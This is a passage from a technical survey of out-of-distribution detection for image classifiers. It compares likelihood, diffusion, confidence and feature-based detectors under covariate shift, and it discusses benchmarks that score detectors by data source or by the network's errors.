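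Zhang and Wischik are right about the mathematics, but their argument suggests that Ren and colleagues' score is over-sensitive. If both of Ren and colleagues' models were perfect, their ratio would be the best possible test for randomly damaged pixels. The average log ratio would be positive on clean images and negative on images damaged at the rate used in training. Scattered sensor noise should therefore push the score toward an alarm, even on images that the classifier still gets right. The effect of dimmer light need not cancel either, because it changes the object's pixels as well as the background's. The score stays the same only if the lighting change shifts both log-likelihoods by the same amount, and training q does not ensure this.

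The lemma also guarantees the best result only against the alternative that the engineer picked. An operator who doesn't know what will go wrong still has to guess at an alternative, even if the test that follows is principled.

### Noise, blur and two-sided tests

Harmless changes can raise or lower an image's likelihood. In *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024) tested generative models on corrupted copies of familiar photographs. Glow and a similar model were very sensitive to noise but assigned high likelihoods to blurred and color-shifted images. On ImageNet200-C, which has 15 kinds of corruption, Glow's likelihood had an average AUROC of 36.2%, meaning that corrupted images usually received higher likelihoods than clean ones.

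A detector that flags only low likelihoods would therefore tend not to flag blurred images. Viviers and colleagues count this as a failure because they want to catch faulty sensors regardless of what the images are used for. Their method measures how many standard deviations the log-likelihood is from its training average, in either direction, and adds the same measure for the size of the log-likelihood's gradient. The first term is then the same for a blurred photo whose log-likelihood is three standard deviations above the average and a noisy one that is three below. The average AUROC for Glow rose to 64.5%.

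This improvement may add false alarms for an operator who only wants to know when the classifier is wrong, because the detector now also responds to mild blur that the classifier handles well. Viviers and colleagues did not record the classifier's answers, so their figures cannot be used to determine how many of the extra alarms would be unnecessary.

### Diffusion models

Many recent density-based detectors use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. A typical detector adds noise to the input, uses the model to remove it, and measures how much the result differs from the original. Like Glow's likelihood, this score does not depend on the classifier, although some newer detectors combine it with the classifier's gradients.

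Diffusion models also have the background problem. *Projection Regret* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports that the plain likelihood from a diffusion model reached an AUROC of only 18.0% with CIFAR-10 as training data and house numbers as OOD data. Adding the compressed size of the image raised this to 87.0%. When the OOD data was CIFAR-100, whose photographs have backgrounds much like those of CIFAR-10, the same correction raised the AUROC only from 52.0% to 56.8%.

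Choi and colleagues noticed that adding a moderate amount of noise to an image and then denoising it turns an unfamiliar object into a familiar one while mostly preserving the background. A model trained on churches, for example, turns a bridge into something like a church under the same sky. They measure the visual difference between the input and its reconstruction, then repeat the process on the reconstruction and subtract the second difference from the first. The second round starts from a familiar object, so it measures mostly background error. Subtracting it plays the same role as Ren and colleagues' second model. Their method reached an AUROC of 77.5% on CIFAR-100, compared with 62.0% for an earlier diffusion method.

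This result also concerns missed detections. Choi and colleagues tuned the amount of noise by looking for settings that detect rotated copies of the training images. Like the grayscale tuning, this procedure favors settings that flag familiar objects as out-of-distribution.

Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EigenScore*, measure the model's uncertainty instead. One noisy image could have come from many clean images, and EigenScore adds up the spread of these candidates along the few directions in which they vary most. Over twelve pairs of datasets, its AUROC averaged 86.9%, compared with 58.4% for diffusion likelihood. They argue that unfamiliar images must, on average, produce larger denoising errors than familiar ones. Their inequality shows only that a model trained on the wrong images denoises a given set worse than a model trained on the right ones. It does not compare two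 sets of images under one model, and unfamiliar images may be easy to denoise if they are smooth. In one of their tests with fixed settings, CIFAR-100 against photographs of faces, the AUROC fell to 44.8%, slightly below chance. Every test used a different dataset as the source of unfamiliar images, so it is unknown how the score responds to a dirty lens or a new lamp.

Viviers and colleagues tested a diffusion detector on changes in appearance. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, its AUROC rose steadily from 58.2% at the mildest of five levels to 75.6% at the most severe. If the scores follow normal curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 5% of clean images would flag about 9% of mildly corrupted images and 25% of severely corrupted ones. The detector detected noise and blur well but color shifts poorly.

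Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed breakdown in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Their detector, DISC, compares an image with its denoised versions at several noise levels, using measures of difference that include pixel error, visual similarity and texture. They trained DISC's diffusion model on ImageNet and compared DISC with confidence-based detectors on a ResNet-50.

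| Change or OOD dataset | DISC, all measures | DISC, texture only | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror-image flip | 50.7% | 49.4% | 56.4% |
| Mixed corruptions | 55.7% | 55.5% | 51.6% |
| Black patch | 76.7% | 89.8% | 51.0% |
| MNIST digits | 98.9% | 99.5% | 82.6% |

The diffusion detector barely reacts to flips and only slightly to the mixed corruptions, so it is not over-sensitive to every change of appearance. However, the texture measure easily detects the black patch, while the classifier's Energy scores have almost the same distribution on patched images as on clean ones. Jaziri and colleagues note that a few black pixels hardly alter a network's output although they are clearly abnormal in the image. Under the same normal-curve assumption, a 5% threshold on the texture measure would flag more than half of the patched images.

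This comes close to showing over-sensitivity but does not establish it, because Energy scores can stay similar across a whole dataset even if some images' labels change. A patch can also cover the object that the network should recognize. The images were only 64 by 64 pixels, and by Energy score, CIFAR-10 images looked more familiar than ImageNet's own, so the classifier may not be a reliable way to judge which parts of an image matter.

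Jaziri and colleagues would keep the alarm and add information about its cause. They prove that, under mild conditions, different distributions of inputs can produce exactly the same distribution of any single score, so no threshold on that score can separate them. DISC therefore keeps all its measurements instead of reducing them to one score. A small network trained on labeled examples of each kind of shift identified the kind from these measurements with 62.0% accuracy, compared with 33.7% from the ordinary detector scores combined. An operator could then dismiss alarms about black patches and act on the others, but only if someone had collected examples of black patches in advance.

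## Benchmark experiments that separate changed appearance from new objects

Most of the experiments on density models compared two datasets, such as CIFAR-10 photographs and house numbers. The images in the two datasets show different objects, but they also differ in color, sharpness and framing, so a high AUROC does not indicate which difference the detector detected. To measure over-sensitivity, researchers need one set of images in which only the objects are new and another in which only the appearance has changed.

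### New objects in familiar-looking photographs

Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD, a set of new objects with little change in appearance, for networks trained on ImageNet-1K. They took these objects from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that contains ImageNet-1K. The same procedure produced both collections, so their photographs look alike.

To make sure that the objects were new, Yang and colleagues removed every ImageNet-1K class along with all broader and narrower classes. A broader class such as "frozen dessert" includes ice cream, which the network was trained on. They also removed all living things, because the category tree has gaps there (it does not list cattle under "herbivore", for instance), and violas, which people confuse with violins in photographs. After twenty hours of checking classes by hand and a six-hour final review, 31,807 images in 637 classes remained. Because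 these include no animals or plants, the results do not cover a case like the fox that replaces a dog.

To test changed appearance, they used three existing image sets of known objects. ImageNet-C contains photographs with added noise, blur and other corruptions. ImageNet-R has 30,000 renditions of 200 classes, such as cartoons, origami and tattoos, and ImageNet-Sketch has 50,000 sketches. They tested nine detectors, including MSP, Energy, ViM, the Mahalanobis distance, a nearest-neighbor method and ReAct, which caps unusually large activations in the last hidden layer before computing an Energy score.

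### Comparing shifts at equal distance

Detectors might flag cartoons more readily than new objects because cartoons are further from the training images. To allow for this, Yang and colleagues measured the distance between images using the features of a separate network, trained without labels on a different set of photographs. They divided the renditions and the new objects into 100 groups each by distance to the nearest ImageNet-1K image, and calculated how well each detector on a ResNet-50 separated each group from ImageNet-1K.

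At similar distances, Energy, ViM and ReAct separated renditions from in-distribution images better than they separated new objects from them. Yang and colleagues fitted a line, AUROC = α + β × distance, to each dataset. For Energy, the 95% confidence interval for the intercept α was 0.85 to 0.874 for renditions and about 0.755 to 0.779 for new objects. The intervals for renditions and new objects also did not overlap for ViM and ReAct, but they did for MSP.

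The comparison has two weak points. The intercept α is the line's value at a distance of zero, so it measures the gap between the datasets only if the two lines are roughly parallel. The distances also depend on the features of the separate network used to measure them. If those features barely reflect drawing style, then at the same measured distance, a cartoon has changed more than a photograph of a new object.

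The zoomed ostrich avoids the second problem, because the object and the network's answer stay the same. The zoom lowered the network's confidence from about 100% to 98%. Before the zoom, the photograph ranked above more than 99% of the new-object images under MSP, Energy, ViM and ReAct. Afterward, it ranked above 95.3% of them under MSP, 83.7% under Energy, 61.6% under ViM and 61.4% under ReAct. Energy and MSP both use only the logits, so the larger drop under Energy means that the top logit shrank but stayed well ahead of the others.

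A drop in rank sets off an alarm only if it crosses the threshold. If the threshold flags 75% of new-object images, an image must outrank 75% of them to pass. At that threshold, the zoomed ostrich would pass under MSP and Energy but set off an alarm under ViM and ReAct. If the threshold flagged half of the new-object images, it would pass under all four. The ostrich is a single image that Yang and colleagues chose as an illustration.

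### False alarms on correctly classified images

Yang and colleagues applied the same 75% threshold to whole datasets and counted alarms only on images that the network had classified correctly. Every alarm in the table is therefore false in the sense that the network's answer was correct.

| Detector | Clean photographs flagged | Corrupted photographs flagged | Renditions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
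| MSP | 18.0% | 53.6% | 41.9% |
| Energy | 19.3% | 67.4% | 61.2% |
| ReAct | 27.1% | 73.5% | 68.0% |
| ViM | 22.2% | 85.3% | 68.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 59.0% | 91.7% | 80.2% |
| Nearest neighbor | 57.8% | 92.3% | 83.1% |

ViM and MSP flagged similar shares of clean photographs as out-of-distribution, but ViM flagged 85% of corrupted photographs, while MSP flagged 54%. This is stronger evidence of over-sensitivity than the ostrich example because it covers thousands of images and measures how often each detector flagged them.

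The nearest-neighbor and Mahalanobis figures partly reflect how poorly both detectors recognize these new objects. A threshold strict enough to catch 75% of the new objects also flags more than half of the clean photographs. A rough correction is to assume that scores follow normal curves of equal width and to move each detector's threshold until it flags 5% of correctly classified clean photographs. MSP would then flag about 26% of the corrupted photographs, the nearest-neighbor method 34%, Energy 37% and ViM 57%. By this estimate, the nearest-neighbor method is no more over-sensitive than Energy.

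A network's output can change in the stricter senses even when its label stays correct. MSP's alarm rate tripled, which can happen only if the corruption lowered the network's confidence. Some of the other detectors' alarms were probably for the same images, which the network labeled correctly but with much lower confidence. Yang and colleagues do not break down their results by severity, so their figures do not show how many alarms a slight blur would cause.

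### Results across 13 networks

They also repeated the comparison on 13 convolutional networks and averaged the results. The table gives the AUROC for separating ImageNet-OOD from each set of known objects.

| Detector | Clean photographs | Corrupted photographs | Renditions | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 79.8% | 55.5% | 48.0% | 46.4% |
| Energy | 79.9% | 51.5% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| ViM | 79.8% | 46.4% | 35.9% | 31.8% |
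| Mahalanobis | 64.8% | 43.6% | 37.8% | 30.7% |
| Nearest neighbor | 59.3% | 39.7% | 36.9% | 26.3% |

ViM scored a sketch of a known object as less familiar than a photograph of a new object in about 68% of pairs. No detector did better than chance on renditions or sketches. But these images differ greatly from photographs, and networks misclassify many of them, so some of the low scores are warranted.

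The ImageNet-OOD results also cast doubt on earlier rankings of detectors. ViM beat MSP by 4.3 points on OpenImage-O, a set of new objects from a different source, but its lead disappeared on ImageNet-OOD. Yang and colleagues examined the images on which the two detectors disagreed most and found that ViM tends to flag pictures that resemble textures. OpenImage-O has more of these pictures than ImageNet-OOD, so part of ViM's advantage there came from the images' appearance.

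MSP also had the highest AUROC in every comparison when the detectors had to find misclassified images along with new objects, a standard that other studies have since examined more widely. On clean photographs, a detector that uses the highest logit beat MSP by 0.7 points at finding new objects but lost by 2.8 points under that standard. The highest logit was slightly worse than MSP at separating correctly classified photographs from new objects (86.3% against 86.9%). It did better only on misclassified photographs (61.8% against 54.7%), which it more often rated as more familiar than new objects. It therefore avoided alarms that count as false by data source but that an operator looking for errors would want.

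Averaging over networks matters because detector results vary a lot from one network to the next. In *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023) trained the same ResNet on CIFAR-10 ten times, changing only the random seed. The standard deviation of its accuracy was only 0.31 points, but the AUROC of a nearest-neighbor detector on house numbers differed by 50 points between the best and worst seeds. Detectors that use logits varied less. This fits the theory, since training leaves distances in much of the feature space unconstrained. Because of this variation, a result from a single network, like that of the matched-distance experiment, could change after retraining.

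### Detectors on untrained networks

Yang and colleagues then tested the detectors on five ResNet-50 networks with random weights. They reasoned that an untrained network has no familiar inputs, so every AUROC should be near 50%. The AUROCs for new objects were near 50%. But the detectors flagged severely blurred photographs as unfamiliar, rated severely noisy photographs as more familiar than clean ones, and tended to accept renditions. Two other network designs showed the same pattern, except for ViM on one of them.

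A likely explanation is that blur removes fine detail and so weakens the activations even when the weights are random, while noise strengthens them. If so, part of a detector's reaction to blur comes from the network's design rather than from what it learned.

The reasoning is sound for MSP and Energy but less so for ViM, which takes its reference directions from the features of training images. ViM therefore has a reference for familiar inputs even in an untrained network, and blurred photographs do differ from that reference. The test also cannot predict alarms in a working system, because training changes how a network responds. With untrained networks, noisy images scored as familiar, whereas trained networks gave many corrupted photographs low scores.

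### Full-spectrum tests

Full-spectrum tests add altered images of known objects to the in-distribution group and leave the OOD group unchanged. Zhang and colleagues ran them on a large scale in OpenOOD v1.5. Their in-distribution group combined 45,000 clean ImageNet-1K photographs with the renditions, 10,000 corrupted photographs and ImageNet-V2, a newer collection of 10,000 ordinary photographs of the same classes. The corrupted photographs were split equally among 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. The AUROC on near-OOD data fell by more than 10 points for most detectors, and from 76.0% to 60.8% for MSP.

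The clean photographs raise the mixed group's AUROC, which is the weighted average of the AUROCs of its parts. For MSP, this implies an AUROC of about 47% on the 50,000 added images alone, close to the 48.0% that Yang and colleagues found for renditions with a different set of new objects.

The network's accuracy also fell, from 76.2% on clean photographs to 54.4% on the mixture. By the same arithmetic, it classified only about 35% of the added images correctly. The benchmark counts an alarm on any added image as a mistake, but an operator who wants to catch errors would want alarms on the nearly two-thirds that the network misclassified.

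Zhang and colleagues give two reasons for counting such alarms as mistakes. First, a person who sorts dogs from cars would not call a blurred dog something new. Second, if the classifier withholds its answer whenever the detector raises an alarm, any ability it has to handle blur goes unused. The second reason applies only to images that the network classifies correctly.

MOS, which sorts the classes into broader groups and uses both levels, had the smallest fall, from 72.9% to 66.2%. Training on blended and distorted copies of the photographs, a technique called AugMix, raised MSP on the mixture from 60.8% to 63.1% and SHE, which compares an image's features with a stored pattern for each class, from 61.2% to 69.7%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that varied training images push a network to rely on features tied to the object. Such features should change less when only the appearance changes.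 *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports full-spectrum results in which a new detector performs about as well as similar methods, but an older one, ASH, still scores higher.

### Grading the size of the shift

Pooled results like these do not show how large a change must be before a detector reacts. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used CLIP, a network trained to place images and their captions close together in one feature space, to grade the changes. They wrote sets of texts that differed only in the object or only in the style, then learned a transformation that puts object differences in one half of the features and style differences in the other. The same transformation works for images because CLIP aligns them with text. To check the separation, they classified ImageNet-1K photographs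 with each half. Accuracy was 67.5% with the object half and 7.3% with the style half, compared with 70.1% with the full features.

The researchers graded ImageNet-21K photographs from one to eight on each scale by distance from ImageNet-1K. They also generated images in 51 styles, including stained glass and cut paper, because the photographs vary little in style. They treated every graded set as OOD and tested eight detectors on a ResNet-50. The table gives the average change in AUROC, in percentage points, for each step up a scale.

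| Detector | Photographs: object | Photographs: style | Generated images: object | Generated images: style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | +5.6 | −2.0 | +2.3 | +0.2 |
| Nearest neighbor | +6.6 | −2.2 | +3.3 | +1.7 |
| Mahalanobis | +3.5 | −2.0 | +2.7 | +2.9 |

The results for real photographs are evidence against over-sensitivity. The detectors reacted mainly to the objects, and they rated images in an unusual style as slightly *more* familiar. For the generated images, the Mahalanobis detector reacted as strongly to a one-step change in style as to a one-step change in object. Its AUROC rose by about 20 points from the mildest style to the most drastic, compared with less than 2 for MSP.

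The size of the style change may explain much of the apparent conflict with ImageNet-OOD, whose renditions and sketches look more like the generated images than like ordinary photographs. The two studies also measured different things, since Long and colleagues mostly varied the style of new objects and so did not test how often a detector flags a known object in a mildly unusual style. In addition, a step on one scale may not be the same size as a step on the other, and generated images have quirks that a detector can pick up.

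### Vision-language detectors under noise

CLIP can also serve as the detector. Lee, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection*, compared each image with two sets of text prompts. One set named the known classes ("a photo of a dog"), and the other described unknown things ("an unrelated object"). If sᵢ is the similarity between the image and prompt i, the score is

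exp(s_best/τ) / [exp(s₁/τ) + … + exp(s_N/τ)]

where s_best is the highest similarity to any known class, τ is a constant and N counts the prompts in both sets. With one version of CLIP, this reached an average AUROC of 92.6% on four OOD datasets, compared with 87.8% for the best detector on an ordinary classifier.

They then added increasing amounts of noise and blur. The AUROC stayed fairly stable for most types, even at high severity, although scattered black and white pixels lowered it more noticeably. Rewording the prompts did more harm. Lee, Cao and colleagues conclude that CLIP's features capture the content of an image and are largely unaffected by damage to its pixels. The formula may also help, because if noise lowers an image's similarity to every prompt by the same amount, the numerator and denominator shrink by the same factor and the score does not change.

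However, these experiments corrupted both the known and the new images, and they set the threshold during evaluation. AUROC depends only on how the two groups' scores rank against each other, so it stays the same when both shift together. An operator's threshold is already fixed, so the same shift can change how many images the detector flags.

Adding new objects to the dimmer-lamp example shows this. Suppose their scores follow the same normal curve as those of known images, but centered on −2 instead of 0. The AUROC is then 92%, and a threshold that flags 5% of known images misses 36% of new objects. These figures are close to the averages for CLIP on clean images, where the share missed was 33%. The table shows the possible effects of different corruptions.

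| Situation | AUROC | Known images flagged | New objects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 92% | 5% | 36% |
| All scores fall by 1, same threshold | 92% | 26% | 9% |
| All scores fall by 1, threshold reset | 92% | 5% | 36% |
| Only new objects' scores rise by 1, same threshold | 76% | 5% | 74% |

In the second row, false alarms increase fivefold, as they did under the dimmer lamp, but the AUROC does not change. The stable curves for CLIP are consistent with either of the first two rows. To find out which row applies, someone would have to fix the threshold on clean images and count the alarms on noisy ones.

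### When both groups change and AUROC falls

In the last row, AUROC falls but false alarms do not increase, which is the opposite problem. This problem matters for two other studies that changed known and new images together.

Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection*, split ImageNet-1K into 500 known and 500 new classes, placing closely related classes in different halves, such as Dalmatians in the known half and Great Pyrenees in the new one. They tested nine CLIP-based detectors on the plain photographs, then on a mixture of renditions, corrupted photographs and newly collected photographs from both halves. All nine got worse, by 3.7 to 7.3 points. The detector called MCM, which uses only prompts for known classes, fell from 74.3% to 68.8%. CLIP's resistance to noise therefore does not extend to every change of appearance.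 The drop alone does not show whether the detectors flagged more known images as new or missed more new ones.

In the tests by Noda and colleagues, a version of MCM that adds patch-level comparisons lost 4.6 points, slightly less than the 5.5 that MCM lost. One might have expected it to lose more, because *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) argues that patch-level evidence reveals subtle differences but also exposes a detector to noise and irrelevant background.

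Noda and colleagues also used wildlife camera photographs, whose appearance changed because some cameras were at new locations. One CLIP-based classifier was about as accurate at new locations (41.4%) as at familiar ones (40.8%), so the change was benign for that classifier. These photographs would make a good test of needless alarms, but Noda and colleagues report a single AUROC for both kinds of location together.

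Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, applied 15 kinds of corruption at the highest severity to both known and new images. On ImageNet, the detectors that rely on statistics from the training data, such as ViM and the nearest-neighbor method, dropped to an AUROC of about 50%. But positions along a line in feature space from the average new image to the average known one still separated the two groups well. The corruption had changed the direction of this line, so a reference fixed during training no longer matched it.

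The detector DART estimates both averages from the incoming images and updates them with each batch. Its AUROC on the corrupted ImageNet tests was at least 9 points higher than that of the other detectors. Updating the averages as the weather or camera changes should also prevent many false alarms, since a known image no longer has to resemble a clean training photograph. However, in the main tests, half of the images in each batch showed new objects. DART's updating step always divides a batch into a more familiar and a less familiar group, so it would still treat some known images as new in a batch with no new objects.

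## Studies that score detectors by the network's errors

The full-spectrum test in OpenOOD v1.5 counts every alarm on an altered photograph of a known object as a mistake, even if the network misclassified the photograph. Several groups of researchers argue instead that a detector should reject the inputs the network gets wrong and accept those it gets right, however unfamiliar they look.

### Model scope

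Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, call the detection of a network's errors out-of-model-scope detection. They define the network's scope as the set of inputs x for which its output f(x) equals the correct output Ω(x). A perfect monitor raises an alarm on every input outside that set and on none inside it. A perfect OOD detector does the same for the set of inputs drawn from the training distribution. Replacing the network with a different one changes the scope but not the training distribution.

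The table shows what a detector should do under each standard.

| | Network's answer is right | Network's answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | Accept, by both standards | Accept by data source, reject by model scope |
| **Unfamiliar input** | Reject by data source, accept by model scope | Reject, by both standards |

A blurred dog that the network still labels "dog" belongs in the lower left cell. An alarm on it counts as correct when detectors are scored by data source, but as a false alarm when they are scored by model scope. Guérin and colleagues describe such false alarms as a loss of availability, because the system withholds a valid answer. They describe it as a loss of safety when the detector accepts a familiar input that the network gets wrong. The network is always wrong about new kinds of object, so needless alarms on unfamiliar inputs come only from covariate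 shift and from adversarial attacks that fail to change the answer.

They also argue that model scope is easier to define than "in-distribution". When they brightened CIFAR-10 photographs, a network's accuracy fell by about 13 points but stayed above 80%. The definition of OOD doesn't settle whether those photographs qualify, but anyone with the labels can check whether the network's answers are right. This advantage shrinks when images are badly corrupted. They ask whether one such picture still shows a dog, and if nobody can tell, Ω(x) has no clear value either.

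### What a perfect OOD detector would miss

Guérin and colleagues tested two network designs on each of three datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the house numbers). They paired each dataset with nine OOD sets, three of new objects, three of brightened, blurred or pixelated copies, and three of adversarial attacks, for a total of 54 tests. They first simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the known source of each image. Even when the OOD data were new objects, this detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most tests, because it accepted every in-distribution image that the network had misclassified. It missed more errors when the OOD images were altered or attacked, and it also rejected many images that the network classified correctly.

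For example, suppose a network classifies 94% of 10,000 familiar images correctly and 81% of their brightened copies. It makes 600 errors on the originals and 1,900 on the copies. A perfect OOD detector flags all 10,000 copies, so it catches 76% of the errors, but it also flags 8,100 copies that the network classified correctly. With only 1,000 copies, it would catch 190 of 790 errors, or 24%, so the 7% figure depends heavily on how many OOD images the test contains.

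They then tested six real detectors: MSP and Energy, each with and without ReAct, the Mahalanobis distance, and Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the training features and flags whatever falls outside. The detectors ranked differently when scored on errors than when scored on OOD images. Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of errors but not of OOD images, and the benefit of ReAct was clearest when errors were the target. Where a detector needed a threshold, the researchers used the one with the best F1 score, though an operator would not know that threshold in advance. F1 combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

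Scoring detectors by the network's errors also affects which training images to build them from. One of the networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and these tended to be outliers that enlarged the detector's boxes. Leaving such images out raised the average share of errors that Outside-the-Box caught from 75% to 77%. About 68% of its alarms fell on errors either way, so nearly a third were needless because the network was right on those inputs.

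### Labels set by the deployed network

In *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Averly and Chao (2023) labeled each test image +1 if the deployed network classified it correctly and −1 if it did not. The detector had to predict that label. They used networks trained on ImageNet-1K and tested them on eight sets of images of new objects and four sets of known objects with changed appearance. They compared MSP, the highest logit, Energy, ViM and GradNorm, which uses the network's gradients. They left out ReAct because it can alter the network's predictions and so change the labels.

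Their figures for renditions show how much the results depend on the network. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 36.2% of the renditions correctly, and a CLIP version classified 60.6% correctly. With a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary photographs, MSP flagged 28.4% of the renditions on the ordinary network and 7.7% on CLIP. Scoring by data source treats every rendition as something to flag, so MSP did worse on CLIP even though CLIP was the better classifier. Scoring by the network's errors requires fewer alarms on CLIP, because it misclassified fewer renditions. MSP still missed many errors on both networks. Even if every alarm fell on an error, at least 35.4% of the renditions were both misclassified and accepted on the ordinary network, and at least 31.7% on CLIP.

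MSP was still the best of the five detectors at separating right from wrong answers on familiar photographs, with every network tested, and was generally the best on altered images of known objects. No detector was consistently best on new objects. MSP's strong results agree with those on ImageNet-OOD, where it did best once misclassified images counted as targets.

Averly and Chao also report that detectors separate right from wrong answers on altered images better when the network is more accurate on them. This is partly a result of their measure, the F1 score for picking out correctly classified images, which rises with the network's accuracy even if the detector accepts every image. Such a detector would score 53% on renditions with the ordinary ResNet-50 and 75% with CLIP. Comparisons between detectors on the same network do not have this problem.

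### A wider range of failures

In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) make the same distinction between a "failure label", which depends on the classifier, and an "outlier label", which does not. They compared confidence scores from four research fields on six datasets, including wildlife photographs and tissue slides. The tests covered ordinary images, corrupted images, unseen varieties of known classes, and new classes.

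Their main measure is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). To compute it, they rank the inputs by score, find the error rate among the inputs kept at each threshold, and average those rates. With four inputs, one of them misclassified, the error rates for keeping one, two, three and four inputs are 0, 0, 0 and 25% if the misclassified input has the lowest score, and the average is about 6%. If it has the highest score, the rates are 100%, 50%, 33% and 25%, and the average is 52%. When testing on new classes, they drop misclassified familiar images so that flagging them doesn't affect a detector's result.

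These are the results for vision transformers trained on CIFAR-100, where lower figures are better.

| Test images | MSP | Highest logit | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 1.4% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Corrupted photographs | 6.9% | 7.9% | 8.3% |
| Unseen varieties of known classes | 7.0% | 8.6% | 15.8% |
| New objects (CIFAR-10) | 23.8% | 22.6% | 21.9% |
| House numbers | 45.6% | 45.2% | 47.0% |

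In nearly every test except those with new classes, the best or close to best detector was MSP or a version of it averaged over 50 runs with parts of the network randomly switched off. Jaeger and colleagues also found that standard 32-bit arithmetic hurts MSP's results by rounding many high probabilities to exactly 1, which creates ties. On a vision transformer for CIFAR-10, the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers was 85.9% with 32-bit numbers and 94.9% with 64-bit numbers. Some published comparisons may therefore have understated MSP's performance.

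Like AUROC, AURC depends only on how the scores rank the inputs within a test set, so a detector with a low AURC can still raise many needless alarms at a fixed threshold.

### Why the rankings differ

*Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) attributes the difference to error detection and OOD detection having different optimal rules. Chow's rule is optimal for catching errors and rejects an input when the probability of its most likely class falls below a threshold. The likelihood-ratio test from the Neyman–Pearson lemma is optimal for catching OOD inputs.

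Suppose one feature separates two equally common classes, each normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with means at −2 and 2. At 0 the classes are equally likely, so any answer has a 50% chance of being wrong, but the point is only two standard deviations from each mean. At 6 the probability of the right-hand class is almost 1, but the point is four standard deviations from the nearest mean. MSP therefore rejects the point at 0 first, while a distance-based detector rejects the point at 6 first. The distance-based alarm is needless if a harmless change moved the input from 2 to 6 and the rule linking the feature to the classes still holds, but the operator would want that alarm if the input were a new kind of object.

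### The ranking in 2025 and 2026

Newer detectors have not surpassed MSP at finding errors. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared 22 scores and grouped the top scores that were statistically indistinguishable. On both convolutional networks and vision transformers, scores computed from the class probabilities, including MSP, were best at finding misclassified familiar images. On convolutional networks, Energy and the highest logit did best on new objects close to the training data, while scores based on feature geometry led as the objects became more distant. On vision transformers, the top scores for distant objects included ViM and its residual.

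They also tried to use eight measurements of a network's last layer to predict which scores would perform best. This worked when they moved from one convolutional design to another. On ImageNet networks, a random shortlist did about as well as a predicted one of the same length, so engineers using those networks still have to test detectors on their own network.

*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tests images of familiar and new objects together and counts both misclassified images and accepted new objects as errors. The table gives AURC for a vision transformer on ImageNet-1K.

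| Score | With near-OOD data | With far-OOD data |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 24.1% | 9.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 25.2% | 9.9% |
| Nearest neighbor | 26.1% | 10.3% |
| ViM | 30.0% | 14.0% |
| Energy | 35.6% | 21.4% |
| MSP and Mahalanobis together | 22.6% | 7.7% |

MSP had the best single score on near-OOD data, and one other method narrowly beat it on far-OOD data (9.3%). With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, however, several scores, including Energy and ReAct, beat MSP on far-OOD data.

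In the last row, an input has to pass two thresholds. The table overstates the benefit because its measure uses the pair of thresholds that works best on the test data, so two scores can never do worse than one. In a fairer trial on CIFAR-100, Li, Sha and colleagues chose the thresholds on one set of new objects and tested them on another. The F1 score was 24.4% for MSP, 24.9% for ReAct and 26.0% for the pair. At a given MSP threshold, a second test can only add alarms, but the best pair partly offset this with a lower MSP threshold, 0.927 instead of 0.952.

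Both comparisons use new objects as their OOD data. They confirm that MSP finds errors well, but they do not measure how often any detector rejects a correctly classified image because of blur or new lighting. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reviews earlier evaluations and also concludes that elaborate scores rarely beat simple ones at detecting failures.

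In some fields, even the best available score finds only a modest share of the errors. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) tested confidence scores on programs collected month by month. On one dataset, the 400 samples that the best score rated most uncertain each month included, on average, no more than a third of that month's errors.

### Problems with error labels

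Different networks make different errors, so a benchmark needs new labels for each network. Guérin and colleagues reply that this is easy, since the datasets already include the correct answers and a researcher only has to run the network. That is true for a benchmark, but a hospital with a new scanner may have no labelled images from it, and so no way to check whether last year's results still apply.

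Relabelling also makes scores hard to compare across networks. If a detector scores inputs at random, its AURC on average equals the network's error rate, so a network with 5% errors beats one with 10% even if neither detector works. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) corrects for this by rescaling AURC so that a perfect ranking scores 0 and a random one scores 1. Jaeger and colleagues defend unscaled AURC because operators care how many errors get through, whether the network or the detector prevents them. In their CIFAR-100 example, ConfidNet, a detector trained alongside the network, ranked its own network's errors better than the averaged version of MSP did. But averaging also made the network more accurate, so averaged MSP had the better AURC, at 6.7% against 7.3% for ConfidNet.

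A more serious problem is that flagging an unreadable image counts as a false alarm if the network happens to guess the label correctly. Suppose a camera fault makes 1,000 images unreadable and the network guesses at random. With ten equally likely classes, about 100 guesses are right, so a detector that flags every image gets about 100 false alarms. With two classes, it gets about 500. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* points out that altering an image can make the task ill-posed even though the set of possible labels has not changed.

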